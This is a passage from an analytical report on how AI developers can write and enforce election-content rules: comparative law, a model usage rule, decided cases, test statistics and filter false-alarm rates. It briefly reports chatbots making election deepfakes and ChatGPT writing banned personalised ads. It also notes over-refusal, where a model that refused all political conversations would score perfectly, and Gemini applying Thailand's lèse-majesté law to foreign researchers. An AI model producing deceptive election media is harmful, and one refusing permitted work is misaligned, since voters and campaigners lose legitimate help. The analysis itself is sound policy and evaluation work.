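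The EU AI Act adds three sets of rules that take effect on different dates. Since February 2, 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that impair their decisions and are likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The campaign that sends crime reports at midnight to a frightened voter might fall outside both bans, because fear of burglary isn't a listed vulnerability and a court might not consider a changed vote significant harm.

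The second set covers AI systems intended to influence an election or how people vote. The Act classifies them as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. It exempts tools whose output voters never see directly, such as campaign-planning software. A chatbot that canvasses voters would be high-risk, unlike a general assistant that helps write staff memos. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to December 2, 2027. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that the regulation took effect on July 27.

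Transparency duties are the third, and the law firm COBALT notes that they still took effect on August 2, 2026. People must be told they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. For evident satire, the disclosure can be discreet enough not to spoil the work, which partly answers the objection that defeated California's law. Developers must also mark synthetic output so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market by August had until December 2, 2026 to comply with that duty, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

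The table groups the main laws by what they prohibit. American law generally allows most of these things, although some states have similar rules on deepfakes and labels.

| What the law prohibits | Where | Knowledge or intent | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about a candidate's personal conduct | UK, section 106 | Speaker must show reasonable belief | Before or during an election |
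| Listed false claims, such as about crimes or citizenship | Canada, section 91 | Knows the claim is false and intends to affect the result | Election period |
| Inaccurate and misleading facts in election advertisements | South Australia, section 113 | None, with a narrow defence | No fixed period |
| Manifestly false claims spread massively by artificial means | France, 2018 law | Deliberate spread | Three months before the month of the election |
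| Realistic AI campaign material, even if labelled | South Korea | No intent to deceive needed | Last 90 days |
| Realistic fakes of candidates in online election advertising | Singapore, 2024 law | Applies to flattering fakes too | From the calling of the election to the close of polls |
| Unlabelled synthetic media | India, Brazil, EU | Varies | Year-round in India and the EU, in election advertising in Brazil |
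| Chatbots that rank or recommend candidates | Brazil, 2026 resolution | Applies even if the user asks | Since March 2026 |
| Online political targeting without explicit consent | EU, Regulation 2024/900 | None | Since October 2025 |

### Four designs for a global policy

The simplest design is to apply the strictest rule everywhere. The developer needs only one model and one set of filters, and never has to work out where a user is. But the combined rules would restrict too much. A global version of South Korea's 90-day ban would almost never lapse, because some country is nearly always within 90 days of an election. Brazil's ban on recommendations would prevent a voter in Baltimore from getting help with her judicial races. The developer would also have to apply the laws of countries that jail people for criticising the government, or else abandon the strictest-rule approach by choosing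 which laws to leave out.

A developer can instead set a common minimum and tell customers to obey local law as well. This keeps the policy short, and the minimum can cover conduct that hardly any democracy defends, such as lying about the election date. But most users don't know their local election law. The instruction also gives the developer a reason to suspend anyone whose government objects to what they wrote. Someone who accurately accuses a minister of theft may be breaking local law, and therefore the usage policy too.

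Rules based on the user's location suit laws that bind the developer itself, like Brazil's clause on chatbots. They work less well for people who travel or use a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be elsewhere. A Brazilian in Lisbon can vote for president at the consulate, and a location rule would let ChatGPT recommend a candidate to her. An American on holiday in Rio might be unable to get help with his Ohio ballot, although Brazil's rules are presumably meant for Brazilian elections.

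The last design applies the law of the country holding the election. If someone asks for a leaflet about a Canadian candidate, Canada's rules apply wherever the user lives. This protects that country's voters, including from operators abroad, and the model can usually tell from the prompt which election the user means. Questions about voting procedure have to be handled this way, since the date of a Canadian election is the same for everyone. The danger is that a government's restrictions would also apply to its critics in exile. Gemini 3 Pro did something like this when it cited Thailand's ban on insulting the king to researchers in Australia.

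OpenAI already mixes these designs. Its 2026 election post describes a general approach for elections around the world, and its plan for Brazil adds safeguards specific to that country. A mixture makes sense if the developer uses each design for the problems it handles well. The developer can apply the common minimum everywhere, take voting facts from the election concerned, and use location to determine which legally binding rules to apply.

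### A British user and an American candidate

Suppose a man in Leeds asks an assistant for a social media post saying that a US Senate candidate in Ohio walked out on his first wife while she was having chemotherapy. He heard this on a podcast and believes it, but hasn't checked.

Under the strictest rule, the assistant would require reasonable grounds for the claim, as section 106 does, and a podcast probably isn't enough. Even a court record might not be enough, because Brazil's rules allow limits on voters' posts that offend a candidate's honour or image, and a policy that included those limits might block the claim even if it were true. A voter in Ohio who made the same request would also be refused, even though her claim is about her own senator.

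Under a policy with a common minimum and a duty to obey local law, the assistant would ask for a source, because the accusation is damaging and names a person. If the man had only the podcast, the assistant could help him write that he heard the claim there and hadn't confirmed it. He would then have to find out about British law himself. He might well look up section 106, which doesn't protect a candidate in Ohio because it covers elections held under British law. He could easily miss ordinary English libel law, which applies to him. Repeating someone else's accusation is no defence there, and he would generally have to prove that the accusation was true. The candidate would still have to show serious harm to his reputation, which might be difficult in a country where few people have heard of him.

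A rule based on the user's apparent location would apply British law. A crude version might mistakenly block the post under section 106, while a good one would warn him about libel. But if he connected through a server in Ohio, he would not get the warning, even though his legal position would be the same.

A rule based on the election would apply American law, which would treat his honest mistake leniently because the candidate couldn't win damages without proving actual malice. It would also apply the US ban on foreign nationals spending money to influence American elections, which the location rule would miss. Under that ban, he can generally post his opinion for free but can't pay to promote it to voters in Ohio.

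The mixture gives him the most useful answer. The assistant asks for evidence, declines to present the rumour as fact, and mentions English libel law and, if he plans to pay for promotion, the American ban on foreign spending.

### Governments that use false-news laws against opponents

A duty to obey local law causes the most trouble when the government decides what is false. In April 2018, weeks before a general election, Malaysia made it a crime to spread news that was "wholly or partly false", punishable by up to six years in prison. The police soon began investigating the opposition leader, Mahathir Mohamad, for claiming that someone had sabotaged his plane. He won the election, and parliament repealed the law the following year. In Turkey, a 2022 law allows up to three years in prison for publicly spreading false information about subjects such as security or public order.

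A country can have both reasonable and unreasonable laws on political speech. Singapore's deepfake law is fairly precise, but a separate 2019 law lets ministers order people to publish corrections, and opposition politicians were among the first to receive such orders. A developer therefore has to judge individual laws and orders, and can't just sort countries into free and unfree.

International human rights standards give it a basis for doing so without simply imposing American law. In 2017 the UN's expert on freedom of expression and three regional counterparts declared that general bans on "false news" are too vague to be compatible with those standards. Canada's amended section 91 looks acceptable on that view, because it lists the claims it covers and requires knowledge. Malaysia's law does not look acceptable, and neither does an order to suppress "misleading" criticism of a ministry.

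A false-news law also makes official figures a less reliable test of truth. For 2022, Turkey's statistics office put annual inflation at 64%, while ENAG, a group of independent economists, put it at about 138%. If a Turkish opposition campaigner wants a leaflet using the higher figure, an assistant that replaced it with the official one would be enforcing the government's position. The assistant can instead attribute the figure to ENAG, mention the official one, and warn her privately about the law so that she can decide how much risk to take.

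A developer that stays in the country can make suppression slower, narrower and more visible. It can insist on a written order that cites a specific law, challenge the order in court, and comply only with the part it can't avoid. If it has to block something, it should do so only for users in that country and tell them a legal order is the reason. It should apply the restriction with a filter rather than train it into the model, because a trained restriction is hard to undo and may affect users in other countries. The uneven refusals that the Oversight Board found may be an example of this.

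The developer can also refuse to have the model state a falsehood as fact. If a legal order bars the model from discussing a minister's finances, telling voters about the order is bad for them, but much better than telling them the minister is honest. If the government forbids even that notice, the developer can withdraw election answers from the country and keep the rest of the service running. Voters would lose useful help, so the developer should do this only if narrower measures have failed.

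Where a company keeps its staff and data affects how long it can resist a government's demands. In September 2021, as voting began, Google and Apple removed an app from their Russian stores. The app, made by Alexei Navalny's movement, told people which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party. The companies had refused for weeks but gave in after officials threatened to prosecute their employees in Russia. An AI developer that expects similar demands can serve a country without basing staff there, store conversations on servers elsewhere, and delete political conversations quickly.

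Handing over a user's identity is different from blocking an answer, because the user may go to prison and the developer can't reverse that. If a government demands the name of the person who drafted an opposition leaflet, the developer should refuse, even if it loses access to that country's market.

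## Writing the rule, deciding test cases and measuring errors

A model has seconds to decide whether to write a leaflet, and a reviewer may have a few minutes for each flagged account. That is too little time to study English libel law or Brazil's electoral resolutions, so an election rule has to be short. Customers also have to be able to understand it before they start work.

### A model rule

This version fits on one page:

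> You may use our models to argue for or against any candidate, party, ballot measure or cause. You may be one-sided, harsh or funny, and you may urge people not to vote. You may not use our models to:
>
> 1. give people false information about when, where or how to vote, who may vote, or what will happen to them if they do;
> 2. invent facts, quotations, documents or statistics and present them as real, or otherwise lead people to believe a specific claim that you know is false;
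> 3. make an image, video or recording that a stranger would mistake for a genuine record of a real person saying or doing something they did not, unless that person agrees;
> 4. invent speakers or supporters, or hide who is behind a message that claims to be independent;
> 5. exploit a voter's known weakness with a message that would stop working if you explained why you chose it for them;
> 6. break an election law on our published list for the country whose voters you are addressing.
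>
> If you send AI-written political messages in bulk, you must say in each one that AI wrote it, have a person approve every claim, and publish every version.
>
> We may decline a request because of its content. We will close your account only after a person has reviewed the evidence, and you can appeal.

The opening permission matters as much as the prohibitions, because a reviewer can cite it in favour of a harsh but honest leaflet. The rule leaves out Anthropic's phrase "false or misleading information", which could cover ordinary advocacy. It also sets conditions for scaled messaging, whereas OpenAI bans it.

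The published list of laws replaces a general duty to obey local law. The developer can include Brazil's labelling requirement and leave out a false-news law that ministers use against their critics. Customers can see which laws the developer will enforce, and journalists can ask why a law was included.

### Six questions in order

Whoever applies the rule can ask six questions and stop at the first yes. If every answer is no, the model should help.

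| Question | Evidence | Who can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does it misstate voting procedure? | The election office's current page | The model, if it can search; a filter, for false dates and methods already in circulation |
| Does it fabricate evidence? | The user's instructions, and a source for each quotation or figure | The model |
| Does it fake a real person? | The finished file without its caption, and any proof of consent | A filter for likenesses; a reviewer for consent |
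| Does it invent a speaker or hide a sponsor? | Who will sign, who is paying, and what else the account has requested | An investigator, unless the user tells the model |
| Does it exploit a vulnerability? | The voter's data, and the instruction that connects it to the message | The model; a reviewer before any penalty |
| Does it break a listed election law? | Which country's voters the message addresses, and where the user is | Lawyers, who write the list; the model applies it |

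The questions are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest. An election date can be checked on an official page, and a user who wants a fabricated quotation usually has to ask for one. Judging whether a message exploits someone's grief takes more thought, so it makes sense to ask that only if the simpler questions haven't settled the case.

A yes means the model shouldn't write what the user asked for, but it can often write something close. For example, it can offer a reminder with the correct date instead of the false one, or a letter that the campaign signs in its own name.

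People who ask for a letter about buses rarely mention who will sign it. When they don't, the model should assume that the signer is real and help, because most people want to send the letter under their own name. The consultant with fifty invented residents will get his first few letters this way, but investigators can still find him from the rest of his account. When a request involves voting procedure, the model can look up the date, so it should do that instead of making an assumption.

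Models are also bad at telling whether an uploaded file is authentic. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, ran between February and August. The chatbots consistently rebutted false claims about elections, but most of them couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the file themselves. If a user uploads a clip of a candidate confessing to a crime and wants a post about it, the model shouldn't present the clip as authentic. It can ask where the clip came from and look for reporting on it.

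### Eleven decided cases

The table applies the questions to eleven requests and compares the answers with the OpenAI and Anthropic policies in force in late November 2026.

| Request | Answer and reason | OpenAI's text | Anthropic's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-sided op-ed for a mayoral candidate | Write it: readers expect advocacy, and the author signs it | Allowed, since one op-ed isn't scaled messaging | Allowed, unless a reviewer treats an omission as "misleading" |
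| 5,000 truthful emails, each tailored to one voter | Write them if the campaign meets the bulk conditions | Forbidden, even with human review | Allowed if the emails don't conceal their artificial origin |
| A text message with the wrong election date | Decline, give the right date and offer a correct reminder | Forbidden as election interference | Forbidden as false information about voting |
| A labelled satirical song in a senator's voice | Make it: nobody would take it for a real recording | Probably allowed | Allowed if the label is clear |
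| A debate line saying that a councillor "voted to defund the police" | Write it, and suggest a more exact version | Allowed, since a person will deliver it | Allowed, unless a reviewer finds it "misleading" |
| An invented quotation in which an opponent admits to taking a bribe | Decline: it is fabricated evidence | Forbidden as deceit | Forbidden as a fabricated statement |
| Fifty letters to newspapers from invented residents | Decline, and offer one letter for the campaign to sign | Forbidden: the help page lists "fake voter letters" | Forbidden as fake personas |
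| A party's leaflet urging voters to boycott a referendum | Write it: the argument is honest and the party signs it | Forbidden, if read literally | Allowed |
| Fake voting notices for a poll workers' course | Write marked samples set in an invented county | Unclear: no stated exception for training | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Accurate crime reports, sent at midnight to a voter who fears burglary | Decline, and offer a daytime leaflet on policing | Forbidden as individual targeting | Possibly forbidden as manipulation |
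| A voter in Brazil asks whom to choose | Compare the candidates, but don't recommend one | The policy governs customers, and she breaks no rule by asking | The same |

**The emails** pass all six questions, so the decision depends on the conditions for bulk messages. The campaign can't get round OpenAI's ban by having ChatGPT write the text and other software send it, because OpenAI also forbids connecting campaign messages to outside distribution tools. Anthropic's policy bans spam without defining it, and some recipients will certainly call the emails spam if the campaign bought their addresses. A campaign that writes to its own subscribers should be safe. In the European Union, it would also need each voter's explicit consent before using their data to choose their message.

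**The song** is a comedian's request for a recording of a senator singing, in rhyme, about her love of potholes. It is easier to judge than the mock Harris ad, in which an AI voice spoke as a candidate might, because a stranger who heard the song without its title would know it was a joke. The model should still check the lyrics for false claims about her positions, like those in the Talarico song.

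Anthropic's policy relies more on the label. It forbids synthetic media that falsely appears to come from a real candidate unless the maker discloses that it is synthetic. Read by itself, that clause would allow a realistic fake confession with a small "AI-generated" notice in the corner. The model rule would not allow it, because the notice can disappear when someone reposts the file.

**The debate line** has a basis in fact if Councillor Diaz voted for a budget that moved $2 million from police overtime to a team that answers mental health calls. "Defund" suggests a bigger cut, and Diaz will say so in her reply. The model can propose "Diaz took $2 million from the police", which is harder to rebut and probably more damaging. If the candidate prefers the original, the model should write it. It should refuse "Diaz voted to abolish the police department", because there was no such vote.

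**The boycott leaflet** is the case where OpenAI's text differs most from the model rule. "Demobilization activities" appears to cover more than organised deception, because OpenAI wrote in its election post that it acts when someone tries to use its tools to "discourage participation", and it lists this separately from misleading people about where content came from. An open call to stay home discourages participation, so the party would risk its account. OpenAI could fix this by adding Anthropic's qualification, "through deception or intimidation".

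**The training notices** arguably fall outside Anthropic's ban on content that falsely appears to come from a *real* election authority, because their county is invented. But the clause on false information about voting procedures isn't limited to real authorities, so the clerk still depends on a sensible reviewer. Anthropic already lets customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for access with adjusted safeguards. It could open a similar programme for election offices, which are few and easy to verify.

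**The midnight crime reports** may fall outside Anthropic's rule on manipulation, which covers anyone who develops, deploys or supports "a product or service" that uses manipulative techniques. A firm that sold midnight messaging to campaigns would clearly be offering a service, but a campaign writing to one voter may not be. OpenAI's rule correctly prohibits the reports without having to define manipulation, because it forbids customers to decide which voter should get which message. But the same rule stops a campaign from sending a leaflet about policing to a voter who asked for one.

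**The Brazilian voter** has done nothing wrong. Brazil's rule binds the company, which has to apply it through the model's instructions or a filter.

### Testing with paired prompts

A developer can turn decided cases into a test by writing many versions of each and counting the model's mistakes. In Anthropic's April test of 300 harmful and 300 legitimate prompts, a model that refused everything or helped with everything would have scored 50%.

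Claude Opus 4.7 made no mistakes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of 99.8% works out to one mistake in 600 answers. Anthropic doesn't say whether Sonnet refused a legitimate request or helped with one it should have refused.

A model with a perfect test score may still make errors. Suppose it wrongly refuses a fraction *p* of all legitimate requests. If the test prompts are like a random sample of those requests, the chance that it makes no errors on 300 prompts is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At *p* = 1%, this is about 5%. Zero errors in 300 prompts therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the true error rate is below about 1%.

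A shortcut for this calculation is to divide 3 by the number of prompts. To show an error rate below 0.1%, a developer therefore needs to test about 3,000 legitimate prompts without a mistake. The same arithmetic applies to harmful prompts, so a model with a perfect score on 300 of them might still help one fraudster in a hundred.

Even 1% may be optimistic, because test prompts are not a random sample of real traffic, and sorting them in advance into harmful and legitimate tends to remove the hardest ones. A better test would include a third group of ambiguous requests, such as the training notices, and give credit for asking a useful question or offering an honest version of what was requested.

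On the longer test, which uses simulated influence operations, Opus scored 94% and Sonnet 90%, but Anthropic doesn't give the number of conversations. If there were 100 for each model, a four-point gap could easily be chance.

All the simulated conversations also seem to have been hostile, so a model that refused every long political conversation would have scored 100%. Here too the developer could use pairs of conversations. In one, a union organiser asks for fifty letters, one at a time, and mentions partway through that fifty bus drivers will read and sign them. In the other, the wording is almost identical, but the user accidentally reveals that the drivers don't exist. A model should write all the letters in the first conversation and stop in the second as soon as it learns the drivers don't exist.

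Anthropic has changed the longer test since April, introducing a new set of multi-turn election conversations in July. It found that Claude Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses on the new set than Opus 4.8 did. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn testing generally. The newer results aren't comparable with the earlier 94% and 90% because the election conversations changed.

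In the July results, Claude handled harmful requests better on Claude.ai, where a system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt, which is a warning for customers who build their own products. A campaign that wants thousands of messages will probably use the API, so AI developers should publish separate scores for it.

### Tests by outsiders

The best-known outside test of a campaign ban is now mainly of historical interest. Jesse McCrosky ran it for the Mozilla Foundation (2024) and found that ChatGPT readily wrote the personalized campaign ads that OpenAI's policy forbade.

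McCrosky used no special tricks. He concluded that OpenAI had probably neither trained the model to refuse such requests nor instructed it to in a system prompt. He allowed that OpenAI might be reviewing conversations afterwards, which a five-minute test couldn't detect. His experiment therefore showed that the model didn't apply the ban, but it didn't establish his broader conclusion that OpenAI didn't enforce it.

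Repeating the experiment today would show even less. OpenAI now bans campaign content only at scale, so a handful of ads from one user might not break the rule. A tester would have to violate the policy by running a bulk operation for some time, then see whether OpenAI restricted the account. OpenAI could solve this by letting independent researchers break the rules on designated accounts.

Campaign finance records provide newer evidence about the ban. According to Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report, 39 candidates for Congress reported paying for an OpenAI subscription during the 2026 cycle. The Post concluded that campaigns were using AI to court voters despite the companies' limits. The payments don't prove any violations, since OpenAI lets campaigns use ChatGPT for speeches, memos and budgets. The records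 also don't cover volunteers who use personal accounts.

The Brennan Center's work is the closest current equivalent to Mozilla's test, though it covers false images rather than campaign ads. Its researchers asked chatbots for pictures that would support false claims about elections. They tested again in October, and Ahmed wrote less than two weeks before the midterms that chatbots were still making election deepfakes. The same products argued against election conspiracies in conversation, so a developer that tested only written answers would have missed the problem.

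### What a filter's alarms are worth

A developer can't have people read every political conversation, so it uses filters to choose which ones to examine. Violations are so rare that even if a filter is accurate, most of the users it flags will be innocent.

Take one million conversations, of which 5,100 are about elections and 20 of those break the rules. The developer runs a filter on the 5,100. It catches 95% of the violations, which is 19 of the 20. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 5,080, which is about 51. The filter therefore raises 70 alarms, and only 27% of them are right. The result depends heavily on how often the filter flags innocent conversations:

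| Legitimate conversations wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19 | 5 | 79% |
| 0.37% | 19 | 19 | 50% |
| 1% | 19 | 51 | 27% |
| 2% | 19 | 102 | 16% |
| 5% | 19 | 254 | 7% |

A filter that raised no false alarms on 300 legitimate prompts could still have a false-alarm rate of 1%, or any of the lower rates in the table. To show that more than half of the filter's alarms would be correct, the developer would need to test it on about 800 legitimate prompts and get no false alarms.

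The inputs scale up Anthropic's September shares of 0.51% for election conversations and 0.002% for violations. The second share is based on only about five conversations, so the true number of violations per million could plausibly be from 6 to 47. At a false-positive rate of 1%, about 11% to 47% of the filter's flags would then be correct, so most of the people it flags would have done nothing wrong.

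Restricting the filter to election conversations reduces false alarms. If the developer ran it on all one million conversations, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms along with the same 19 true ones.

Anthropic found that more than 5% of US conversations on Election Day, or over 50,000 per million, were about elections or voting. At that volume, the filter would wrongly flag about 500 conversations per million. If violations rose in proportion, 27% of alarms would still be correct, but reviewers would have ten times as many to read. If violations stayed at 20 per million, fewer than 4% of alarms would be correct.

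The number of violations also depends on the rule. When Anthropic looked back on the 2024 US election, it found that the violations it had seen were mainly political campaigning, which its policy banned at the time. Most honest campaigning no longer violates the policy. Suppose another 100 of the 5,100 conversations asked for ordinary campaign material. Under the old ban, the filter would catch 114 of 120 violations and raise about 50 false alarms, so about 70% of its alarms would be right. It would look much more accurate, but only because 100 honest users now counted as violators. A developer shouldn't take a high share of correct alarms as evidence that its rule is a good one.

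A filter is most likely to wrongly flag honest people who work in politics, because they have so many conversations about elections. If each legitimate conversation has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, someone who has 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 1% for a voter who asks a single question about postal ballots. Counting alarms per account therefore isn't enough to distinguish a press secretary from a fraudster. The developer also needs to know what share of the account's conversations the filter flagged and what the flagged conversations contained.

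How many false alarms a developer can tolerate depends on what an alarm triggers. The 51 false alarms do no harm if each only adds a link to the election office, but if each blocks an answer, 51 people lose help they should have had, perhaps on the last day to register. The 19 true alarms may be important despite their small number, since one false text message can reach thousands of voters. That is a good reason to keep the filter and add a second check. If the second check confirms 90% of the true alarms and only 5% of the false ones, about 17 true alarms and two or three false ones remain. This works only if the second check uses different evidence, such as the rest of the account, because a filter that reads the same sentence will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes.

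### Acting on suspicion

Anthropic's old policy required the company to learn of a violation before it acted against a customer. The new one, as Rijo quotes it, requires only that "we suspect that you may have violated" the rules. Both "suspect" and "may" express doubt, and Anthropic doesn't say how strong a suspicion has to be. An alarm that is right 27% of the time is reason enough to suspect someone in the ordinary sense of the word, so the text would allow Anthropic to close an account on such evidence, although nothing suggests that it does.

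The change still makes sense against networks of fake accounts, and the warnings and limits that came with it let Anthropic take action short of suspension while it investigates. The warnings may not be new in practice, since Anthropic already listed them among its enforcement actions in July, on a page that still referred to what the company had learned.

The policy would be fairer if it tied each response to a level of evidence. A filter's alarm could justify blocking one output or sending a warning. The warning should name the rule and the conversation, so that an honest user can correct a misunderstanding and a dishonest one knows the developer has noticed. Stronger grounds for suspicion, such as one user generating forty letters in forty different voices, could justify a temporary limit on volume, which would barely affect a resident with one letter to write. A reviewer should have evidence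 that the user knew what they were doing before closing an account. If an operation is causing harm at that moment, the developer could suspend the account first and review the case within a day.

Wrongful bans are hard to escape. Anthropic forbids banned users from opening another account or using someone else's, and it forbids other customers from giving them access. A volunteer banned by mistake can't legitimately borrow a colleague's account to finish a leaflet, so she has to appeal.

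In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The bans cover violations of every kind, and many of the accounts were presumably automated or opened in bulk. About 3.5% of the banned users appealed. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or roughly one for every nine appeals.

The 42,000 overturned bans are 0.4% of the total, but that isn't the error rate, because most people never appealed. Some knew they were guilty. Others may not have known they could appeal, or may have moved to another assistant. If those who didn't appeal had been as likely to win as those who did, Anthropic would have closed 1.2 million accounts wrongly. The real number is probably far lower, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal. A developer could estimate it by having staff re-examine a random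 sample of uncontested bans.

OpenAI warns that breaking its campaign rules can lead to "account restrictions or other penalties", but its election post refers to "clear review processes" without describing them. Six days before the vote, Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* that the company had assigned a team to watch for models behaving in unintended ways and users breaking its terms. Such a team could also handle urgent appeals and restore wrongly suspended campaign accounts before the polls close.

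Neither company's published totals show how well it enforces its election rule. After each major election, a developer could report how many accounts it warned, limited and closed under that rule, how many it restored, and how long it took to restore them. It could also publish a few anonymised decisions with reasons, including some in which it allowed a reported message despite judging it harsh and unfair.
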